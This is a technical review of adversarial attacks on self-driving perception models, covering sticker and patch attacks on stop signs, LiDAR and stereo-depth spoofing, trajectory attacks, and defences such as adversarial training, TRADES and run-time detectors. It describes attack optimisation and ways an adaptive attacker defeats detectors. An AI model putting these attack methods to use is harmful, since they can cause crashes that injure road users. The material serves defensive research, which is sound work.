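# Adversarial training and run-time attack detection for autonomous driving models: costs, coverage and combination

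## How driving models see, how they are attacked, and two kinds of defence

Self-driving cars use neural networks to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road, and then into steering and braking. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing out rules. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. It can be an ordinary object, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it that the car's software reads as a speed limit sign.

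Engineers defend against these attacks in two ways. They build a proactive defence into the model before deployment, mainly through adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs. A reactive defence acts at run time, while the car is driving, to detect an attack, remove it or work around it.

### From sensors to steering

When a car with the older, modular design approaches a stop sign, a chain of separate programs handles the sign. A camera supplies an image, a grid of pixels. A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) unit fires infrared laser pulses and turns the reflections into a point cloud, a list of 3D positions. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, describe these clouds as sparse, noisy and unordered, so they need different networks from those used for images. An object detector takes the image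 or the cloud and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence, such as a box in the upper right labelled "stop sign" with a confidence of 0.93.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. Localisation works out where the car is, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning chooses a trajectory, here one that ends at the stop line. The controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

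Kim and Kaur point out that perception is the exposed part of this chain because it handles sensor data directly, whereas planning works from perception's output. A false object in the point cloud can therefore lead to emergency braking that injures passengers. But a detector's error does not always affect braking. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, that a tracker can make up for a missed detection, and that a miss at long range may not matter to automatic emergency braking. Only 25.4% of the work they reviewed tested the effect on the whole driving system.

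An end-to-end model learns the whole path from sensor input to driving output. In its simplest form, it has no object detector. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DAVE-2, a network that predicts a steering angle from front-facing camera images. DAVE-2 does not produce labelled objects, such as a box marked "stop sign", that a person could inspect.

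Industry now uses end-to-end driving models, although in 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that it used modular designs and that end-to-end models were for demonstrations. Tesla moved to end-to-end operation with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is also trained end to end. One part fuses camera, LiDAR and radar readings over time. A second part, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the outputs of both parts to generate trajectories. Waymo still keeps explicit objects and road elements in the model's output, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory.

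Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that many influential end-to-end systems retain intermediate representations, such as object queries and maps of occupied space, and train them to serve the final plan. If a model still outputs objects, a run-time check can compare them with the LiDAR data or with the previous frame. A network that maps images directly to steering outputs only one number, so the check has no objects to compare.

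### How many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of adversarial examples. Its argument can be illustrated with a linear classifier that decides whether a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels shows a stop sign. The classifier multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A total above zero means "stop sign".

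Suppose the image scores +1 and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.05. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. This is about one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary digital image, and nobody would notice it. Changing a single pixel lowers the score by about 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002, so changing all 10,000 lowers it by 2, from +1 to −1, and the model no longer detects the stop sign.

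In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With more pixels, a smaller change to each is enough. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.004, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.02. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

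A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, but an attacker who has the network can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, the attack gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step many times and, after each step, pulls the image back inside the permitted range of change. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) call PGD the standard gradient attack in practice.

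Linearity is a doubtful explanation for why these attacks succeed against deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in networks' behaviour along the direction of an FGSM attack than along random directions, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The worked case therefore shows how tiny changes accumulate, but doesn't explain why deep networks in particular are so vulnerable to them.

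### Patches

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit every pixel, as the attacker in the worked case could. They have no control over the background, and a change of one brightness level would be lost in printing or in the camera. They can, however, make large, visible changes in a small area. An adversarial patch does this with a printed or projected pattern confined to one region of the scene.

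A patch has to keep working while the car moves. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, its angle to the camera changes and the light on it may change too. A pattern computed from a single photograph tends to fail under these conditions. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, solved this by optimising one pattern over many photographs of road signs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, along with artificially cropped and brightened copies. Their method looks for the pattern δ that minimises

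λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over images xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph i. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is small when the model f gives the attacker's chosen label y* across all the photographs.

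The attack used a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti. On a real stop sign, they made the model output the attacker's chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

The models in this experiment were classifiers, which label a picture already cropped to the sign. A car's detector must first find the sign in a full scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another group tried these attacks on the detectors of the time and failed to fool them. But Eykholt and colleagues have since extended their method to a detector, and Shen and colleagues list two papers from 2018 with successful physical attacks on detectors.

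### The threat model

A defender should write down a threat model before choosing a defence, because a claim that a defence works means very little without one. The threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which channel the attack arrives through.

For the stop sign, the attacker's goal could be any of the following:

- Hiding. The detector returns no box for the sign, and the car drives through the junction.
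- Creation. A pattern on a billboard yields a stop sign that is not there, and the car halts on an open road.
- Misclassification. The detector finds the sign and gives it the wrong label. Yan and Yin call the attack targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.
- Shifting a number. The sign keeps its label, but the car misjudges how far away it is, or steers wrongly.

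The last goal gets less attention than it should. A stereo camera judges distance by comparing the views from two lenses, and Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, disrupted that comparison with simple repeating patterns. On one commercial camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The attack used no adversarial machine learning, so a defence that looks only for signs of an optimised pattern may miss it. Steering models predict an angle rather than a label, so Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, count an attack as successful when it shifts the predicted angle by more than a set threshold.

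The channel determines what the attacker can change. The most common channel in the research is an object in the scene, such as a sticker, a poster or an oddly shaped obstacle. Shen and colleagues put 63.0% of attacks in this group. A further 27.8% go through the sensor. Attackers have shone lasers or infrared light into cameras, fired pulses at a LiDAR unit to add false points, and used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. This group also includes placing a translucent film on the lens and jamming, which destroys information rather than forging it, for instance by blinding a camera with a strong light.

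The remaining channel is software, which accounts for 11.1% of attacks (a few attacks use more than one channel). Malware in the image stream can change the picture after the camera takes it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This attacker can make the thousands of tiny changes in the worked case, which the sticker attacker cannot. A defence that searches each image for a compact, high-contrast region may catch the stickers but would miss the malware.

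A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's confidence scores. Black-box attackers often build a substitute model and design an attack on it that they hope will also work on the real one. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey assume white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker without this access could still obtain a close copy of the model by reverse engineering the car's systems.

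An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat both it and the model. For example, if the car rejects signs with high-contrast patches, the attacker adds a contrast penalty to the optimisation and prints duller stickers. Shen and colleagues reviewed eight defence papers, of which only three included any form of adaptive attack. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the wider field, warns that most proposed defences give a false sense of security because they assume an attacker who does not know about them.

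*AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that inject signals into the vision of an end-to-end driving system, but it too tests only against attackers who do not know the detector exists. It argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes hard to achieve. This may be right, but the paper does not show it experimentally.

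A usable threat model for the stop sign might assume that the attacker can cover up to a fifth of the sign's face with stickers, has the sign detector's parameters, and knows that the car runs a patch detector. The attacker's goal would be to make the car miss the sign in daylight as it approaches from 40 metres away to 10.

### Proactive and reactive defence

Deng and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, divides defences into proactive methods, which make the attacked model more robust, and reactive methods, which detect and counter adversarial examples before they reach the model. It lists adversarial training as proactive, along with changes to the training objective, ensembles of several models, and certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input. Its reactive methods are detecting adversarial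 examples and transforming the input. Some papers, such as *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), use "preemptive" instead of "proactive".

If a proactive defence works on the stickered stop sign, the object detector reads the sign correctly and nobody learns that there was an attack. A reactive defence may raise an alarm, or blank out the stickers and run the object detector again. Adversarial training makes training longer and more expensive but adds no computation when the model reads each frame. An extra attack detector needs computing power in the car and may not finish in time.

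"Reactive" and "proactive" have another meaning in computer security, where a reactive defender responds to attacks as they come to light and a proactive one tries to anticipate them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* adopts this meaning and concludes that most of the literature is reactive, since it defends against a known threat. By this definition, much adversarial training would also count as reactive.

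Several defences do not fit neatly on either side, and the surveys disagree about them.

Purification is the hardest defence to classify as proactive or reactive. It alters every input, or a suspicious part of it, to destroy an attack before the input reaches the model. Deng and colleagues' survey calls it "adversarial transformation" and classes it as reactive. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, class it as proactive, including DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs a clean version with a diffusion model. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) classes denoising as proactive and input reconstruction as reactive, although the two do much the same thing.

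Purification runs in the deployed car, but it can treat every frame without waiting for any sign of an attack. It is better classified by when developers add it. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) distinguishes defences that intervene in the network's design or training from those that developers add after training. Purification belongs to the second group, so it is reactive. As is typical of reactive defences, it takes time on each frame and can damage clean images.

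A randomised ensemble varies the model, or the mix of models, that handles each image, so that an attacker has no fixed target. *AdROD* (2026), an example for object detection in driving, uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of other networks. This kind of defence is hard to classify because its developers train the hypernetwork in advance, but the variation takes place at run time. Deng and colleagues' survey and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a catalogue of defences, both classify methods of this sort as proactive. That seems right, because a randomised ensemble neither looks for an attack nor cleans the input. It can still add delay on the road, though, and *AdROD* offers a separate mode for cars that need a faster defence.

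Developers train some attack detectors on attacked images, which adversarial training also needs. In *AD²*, this training changes only the detector and leaves the driving model as it was, so the defence is reactive. Like an adversarially trained model, such a detector may miss attacks that differ from those it was trained on. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* justifies its choice of run-time detection by saying that it needs no adversarial data or additional training. That is true of the paper's own method, which compares the outputs of several perception models, but not of reactive defences in general.

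*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds a third class, "hybrid", for defences that combine a training-time part with a run-time part. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues drop what they call the "legacy" division in their main evaluation and sort defences by mechanism instead. The division is still useful for estimating how much computation a defence needs, because it usually shows whether the extra work is done once, in training, or on every frame while the car drives. Randomised ensembles are an exception, so each defence still needs checking.

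### What to measure

A defence needs several measurements, since an improvement in one often comes at the expense of another.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal | The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had an ASR of 84.8% on frames from a moving car |
| Clean accuracy | Performance on inputs that nobody has attacked | One of their two classifiers labelled 95.7% of ordinary test signs correctly |
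| Average precision (AP) | Standard score of an object detector for one class, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 | A detector that finds every stop sign and reports no false ones has an AP of 1 |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | Mean of AP over the object classes | AP of 0.9 for signs and 0.7 for pedestrians gives an mAP of 0.8 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of unattacked inputs on which an attack detector raises an alarm | Ten alarms in 1,000 ordinary frames is an FPR of 1% |
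| Latency | Time from input to output; for a defence, the delay it adds | At 20 frames a second, a defence that takes 60 milliseconds per frame falls behind |
| Coverage | Range of attacks, objects and conditions in which a defence works | A defence stops stickers on signs by day but not projected patterns at night |

AP summarises a detector's precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) over the whole range of recall (the share of real objects it finds). The detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the user chooses the minimum confidence to accept. Raising that minimum generally increases precision but makes the detector miss more objects, which lowers recall. If a patch hides half of the stop signs and the detector is otherwise perfect, AP drops to about 0.5. False boxes also lower AP, so readers cannot tell from a fall in AP alone whether an attack hides objects or creates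 false ones.

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is only informative alongside the share of real attacks it catches. A detector that flags every frame catches every attack, but its FPR is 100%.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on what is counted. The count may include images that the model would have got wrong without the attack, and for steering models the rate changes with the threshold for success. It also depends on whether success is measured per frame or over a whole approach to the junction. At a per-frame ASR of 84.8%, the model does not output the attacker's chosen label in roughly one frame in seven, and a tracker may need only a few correct frames to stop the car.

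Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs control a simulated or real car, can show whether the car stops. Shen and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks on a full driving system under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often did not match what the car did.

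## Hardening a perception model by adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it correctly classifies a photograph of a stop sign. Adversarial training first alters the photograph so that the network misclassifies it with its current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph as a stop sign.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this procedure as a single objective:

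min over θ of: average over (x, y) in D of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error. D is the data, which stands in for everything the car will see. δ is the change the attacker makes to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. S commonly includes every change that alters no pixel's value by more than ε.

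The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, a search for the permitted change that causes the largest error. The minimum outside them represents training, a search for the weights that keep this worst-case error low on average.

The set S represents the threat model. It should contain faint changes to every pixel if the threat is malware in the image stream, or large changes confined to a small area if the threat is stickers on a sign. A model that resists one kind of change may still fail on the other.

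If the error stays small for every change in S, no permitted attack can succeed on that image. Nobody can try every change, so trainers approximate the maximum error with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it always reached errors of about the same size. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD, but it does not rule out a worse change, so adversarial training is not a certified defence.

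### One training step

Each step of PGD changes the image as follows:

x ← Π[ x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)) ]

As in FGSM, the sign of the gradient gives the direction for each pixel. The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 brightness levels out of 256, α = 2 and seven steps for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the same settings on a photograph of a stop sign, a pixel with a brightness of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. One training step then goes like this:

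1. The attack starts from a random point in the permitted range, so this pixel might begin at 123.
2. The network processes the image (a forward pass), and the trainer traces the error back to the pixels (a backward pass). If the gradient for this pixel is positive, the pixel goes up to 125.
3. The attack repeats this six more times. The pixel goes to 127 and then to 129, which Π pulls back to 128. It turns around if the gradient changes sign.
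4. The trainer runs the finished image through the network once more, this time traces the error back to the weights, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it.

The attack on the next batch of images uses the updated weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, implies that the weight update in step 4 reduces the worst-case error if the attack has found the true maximum and the error function is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case error fall steadily during training.

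Using a weak attack in steps 1 to 3 can leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues replaced PGD with the one-step attack FGSM at a large ε, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. With seven-step PGD, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. A normally trained network of a similar design scores about 95% on clean images and 0% under attack.

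### What training costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and so does the weight update. Training with K attack steps therefore needs K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training, so seven steps should require eight times the work. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues reported 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training, a factor of 6.9. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the slowdown at a factor of K.

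In the car, the hardened model costs nothing extra, because it does the same multiplications on each frame with different numbers in the weights.

One of the two main ways to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training is to attack only a share p of the images. This reduces the computation to p × K + 1 times that of ordinary training, where K is the number of attack steps, according to *Fast AdvProp* (2022). For example, attacking a quarter of the images with seven steps takes 2.75 times as much computation as ordinary training.

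The other is the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the trainer updates both at once. The trainer repeats each batch m times in a row to give the attack several steps on the same images, and makes m times fewer passes through the data to compensate. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The model scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.8% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the seven-step model. Larger values of m reduced clean accuracy further. The method is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

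### Choosing which loss to attack in a detector

Unlike a classifier, an object detector has at least two errors that an attack can maximise: a class loss, which is high when the label is wrong, and a box loss, which is high when the box is in the wrong place. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, tested adversarial training with attacks on the class loss, the box loss or their sum. They trained a fast detector called SSD on photographs of 20 kinds of object and let the attack change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100.

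| Attack used in training | Clean images | Under attack on class loss | Under attack on box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Whichever of the two raises the sum more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on images attacked through the sum of the class and box losses gave the lowest score on clean images and did poorly under attack, even though ordinary training minimises the same sum. Zhang and Wang trace this to conflicting gradients. Brightening a pixel may increase the class loss while darkening it increases the box loss, so a step that follows the sum may not raise either loss much. They instead make two attacked copies of each image, one for each loss, and train on the copy with the higher total loss.

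Later papers support this. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found that attacking the total loss worked about as well as, or worse than, attacking the class loss alone, and also switched to picking one of the two attacks for each image. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) adds that neither loss has an upper limit, so one can grow large enough during training to outweigh the other.

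Hiding attacks usually target the detector's confidence that an object is present. In SSD, "background" is one of the classes, so an attack on the class loss covers hiding. If a detector outputs a separate confidence score, the trainer should include that score in the attack.

### Placing patches

The training above uses faint changes to the whole image. For stickers and posters, the trainer multiplies δ by a mask, so that it affects only part of each object, and allows much larger changes there. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, did this for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Their recipe for each labelled object is:

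1. With a probability of 50%, place a square patch at a random position in the box, usually near the centre. Its side is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so it covers 16% of a square box.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes hurt the detector most.
3. Change the pixels in these squares by up to 64 brightness levels, and every pixel in the whole image by up to 4.
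4. Update the weights and the attack together, using the "free" method with eight replays.

They tested the result on images of people under three white-box attacks that an attacker could carry out physically: a printed patch, clothing with a repeating adversarial texture, and clothing with an adversarial camouflage pattern. The table gives AP on a scale from 0 to 100. The row for faint noise alone comes from an earlier method they used for comparison.

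| Training | Printed patch | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Patches chosen by gradient, and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help, even against a printed patch. Training on faint noise helped far more, although no roadside attacker could produce such noise. The full recipe was the best against all three attacks. Another table in the paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the same model. Zhang and Wang's method, which uses only faint noise, scored 54.6, 1.4 and 34.5 in the same three tests. Li and colleagues attacked the detector's whole loss and did not report combining patches with Zhang and Wang's way of choosing between the losses, so that combination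 may work better.

The other settings can go wrong in these ways:

- **Frequency.** If patches appear too often, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and report people wherever it sees one. If they appear too rarely, it gains little resistance. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, give this warning and use 25%, but neither they nor Li and colleagues report a test of different frequencies.
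- **Position.** If the patch always sits at the same place in the box, the detector can work out the box from the patch and score well in training without learning to see the object. A random position prevents this. Searching for the most damaging position takes many extra passes for every object in the image, which is why Li and colleagues use the gradient instead.
- **Size.** Li and colleagues tried patches with sides of 40%, 60% and 80% of the width of a square box. Going from 40% to 80% lowered AP against printed patches from 78.3 to 63.4, and against textured clothing from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that very large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.
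- **Share of the patch.** Keeping 70% of the small squares instead of 50% cut AP against textured clothing to 19.0, and keeping 30% cut it to 43.7. Choosing half of them at random gave 14.2.

Li and colleagues write that a detector must also start with a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) already adversarially trained on a large image collection. No such backbones were available for the popular YOLO detectors, so they left YOLO out. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the method that uses only faint noise.

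Protection varied a lot between detectors. On FCOS, the full recipe raised AP against printed patches only from 53.9 to 58.0, and training on faint noise alone lowered it to 29.9. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP against textured clothing reached just 16.8. Most of these tests pasted the attack into digital images. The physical-world evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, in which the hardened detector found them in most frames. All the attacks with physical versions hid people, so anyone who needs to protect stop signs would have to test signs separately.

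### Trajectory prediction

A trajectory prediction model works from the recent positions of nearby road users, so another driver can attack it by following a slightly odd path that makes the model's predictions wrong. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) increased prediction error by more than 150% in this way. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) limited the attack to paths that a real car could drive and still increased error by more than 50%.

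For this kind of model, S is a limit in metres on how far each past position may move. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) used limits of 0.5 metres and 1 metre, which is roughly the most a car can deviate without changing lanes. They first applied standard adversarial training to AgentFormer, a leading prediction model at the time. At the 0.5-metre limit, the model's average error under attack fell from 5.09 to 3.81 metres, but its error on ordinary traffic rose from 1.86 to 2.52 metres. They found three causes and changed the training to address each.

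AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible futures, and this randomness makes the gradient unreliable for computing the attack. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the random numbers at their most likely value during that computation.

The model can also learn to ignore its input, because the attacked paths keep changing during training and become an unreliable signal. Cao and colleagues showed this with a model that completes a handwritten digit from its top left corner. After adversarial training, it drew the same digit whatever the corner contained. To prevent this, they train on the original path together with the attacked one and penalise the model if its internal encodings of the two differ too much.

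The last cause is overfitting, which they reduce by generating extra realistic paths with a simple model of how a car steers.

With all three changes, AgentFormer's error under the 0.5-metre attack fell to 2.73 metres, while its error on ordinary traffic was 1.91 metres, only 3% worse than without any defence. Under the 1-metre attack, the error fell from 8.57 to 2.86 metres. When connected to a planner, the original model led to ten collisions under attack and the hardened one to none. Ten cases are too few for a reliable collision rate, but the hardened model's prediction errors under attack were also lower. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) added labels for the meaning of a manoeuvre to the training and reduced the effect of attacks by up to 73%.

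### End-to-end driving

A network that turns an image directly into a steering angle has one output and one loss, so the basic procedure needs little change. Larger end-to-end models contain several modules, each with its own loss. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two of these models, UniAD and VAD. UniAD has modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupied space and planning.

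Their method adds adversarial noise to the camera images and to the signals that pass between modules. An attacker at the roadside cannot alter these internal signals, but training with this noise prepares later modules for mistakes by earlier ones. The attack maximises the sum of all the losses, which worked better in their tests than attacking each module's own loss or the planning loss alone. This differs from what Zhang and Wang found for detectors. Every 100 batches, the method also adjusts the weight of each module's loss so that training doesn't favour one module over the others.

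Training UniAD for one pass through the data took a day, so Zhang and colleagues started from a trained model and adversarially trained it for three more passes. Under a PGD attack, the average distance between the planned and correct paths fell from 2.43 to 1.72 metres. Two further passes reduced it by only another 0.04 metres. On clean images, this error rose from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. They also designed an adaptive attack that injects noise into every module to disrupt the final plan. Adversarial training cut the error under this attack by 58%, but about 2.5 metres remained.

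The results for VAD are much weaker. Its error under the PGD attack fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 metres, while its error on clean images rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, higher than the original model's error under PGD. The hardened VAD also did worse on clean images than under some attacks, which is hard to explain and makes these numbers doubtful. Standard adversarial training helped VAD even less, and under most attacks the model performed worse than with no defence.

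*AD²* notes that very few studies have tested end-to-end models under attack in a closed loop. Zhang and colleagues did so in the CARLA driving simulator, using a noise pattern made without access to the model. The attack cut VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6 and its success rate in emergency braking from 14.5% to zero. With the hardened model, the braking success rate recovered to 11.8%. The driving score recovered to 35.4 according to the results table but only 26.9 according to the text, and the second figure would mean that hardening had barely improved the score. UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the attack, so its results are little help in judging the defence. The noise covered the whole image, so the results don't show how either model would cope with a patch.

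Driving researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean training a driving policy in simulated traffic where other cars behave dangerously. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reduced crashes by 26% compared with a simpler version of this training. Such training makes a car better at handling bad drivers, but there is no reason to expect it to help against an adversarial patch on a stop sign.

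### LiDAR

For a LiDAR detector, the objective stays the same but the permitted changes differ. The attack moves points instead of changing pixel brightness. An attacker can also add points with a laser or remove them by blocking the beam. A point is either present or absent, so the attack cannot use the gradient to add one gradually. The trainer can instead insert some extra points and then use the gradient to move them. The changes should also match how the sensor works. Each laser pulse travels in a straight line, so a false echo can make a point appear nearer or farther along that line, but not to one side of it.

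Researchers have applied adversarial training to LiDAR detectors and to systems that combine several sensors, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study of each. The patch sizes and noise limits used for camera models do not apply to LiDAR, so a team hardening a LiDAR detector has to find its own settings.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Most of the hardened models above do worse on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this is sometimes unavoidable. A simple case with made-up numbers shows why.

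Suppose a model must tell stop signs (+1) from other signs (−1). The sign of one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 independent weak features, each with an average of +0.03 for stop signs and −0.03 for other signs, and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the weak features.

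An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which stays near +1 or −1. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. This resistance lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, and no amount of extra data would recover the loss.

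A method called TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), lets the trainer choose the balance:

min over θ of: average over (x, y) in D of [ J(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of d( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary error on the clean image. In the second, f is the model's output and d measures how much this output changes under attack. A larger β makes the model more stable and usually less accurate on clean images. Cao and colleagues apply the same idea when they penalize differing encodings.

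The made-up case may not fully apply to road signs. People read a stop sign just as well after a faint adversarial change, so it must be possible to be both accurate and robust on such images. Some of the accuracy lost in practice may therefore come from networks that are too small or were trained on too little data.

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training worked well for them. The error on attacked images fell as the networks grew. But a larger network also takes longer to process each frame, which removes some of the run-time advantage of adversarial training.

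The evidence on data is more modest. Extra artificial paths reduced the error of a smaller version of AgentFormer on ordinary traffic from 2.23 to 2.14 metres but barely changed its error under attack. Li and colleagues found that a detector with an adversarially trained backbone beat one without it on both clean and attacked images, but the two detectors also differed in other ways.

How much accuracy a detector loses on clean images depends heavily on the attack used in training. Zhang and Wang's detector dropped from 72.1 to 48.0 mAP after training on images in which every pixel could change by up to 8 levels. Li and colleagues' detector dropped only from 96.2 to 95.4 AP on one set of clean images of people, and improved from 86.4 to 92.5 on another. These results don't settle whether a detector has to lose any clean accuracy to resist physical attacks.

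### Repeated rounds of attack and hardening

After a developer hardens a detector, an attacker can design a new patch against the hardened version. Bayer and colleagues studied what happens when the two sides keep taking turns. They call a patch designed to attack an ordinary detector a first-order patch, and a detector trained on such patches a first-order detector. A second-order patch is designed to attack a first-order detector, and so on.

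The experiment used YOLOv10, a real-time detector, and only attacks that hide people. In each round, the researchers trained the detector on the COCO photographs with a patch on a quarter of the people, and they continued up to fifth-order detectors. The experiment had four versions. The attacker made either one or three new patches per round, and the developer trained either on the latest patches only or on all patches so far.

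They made separate test patches in the same way and placed them on about half of the people. Any object stuck on a person hides part of that person, so they also measured AP with plain grey squares. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary detector had an AP of 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey squares. The effect of a patch is the further drop below the grey-square score.

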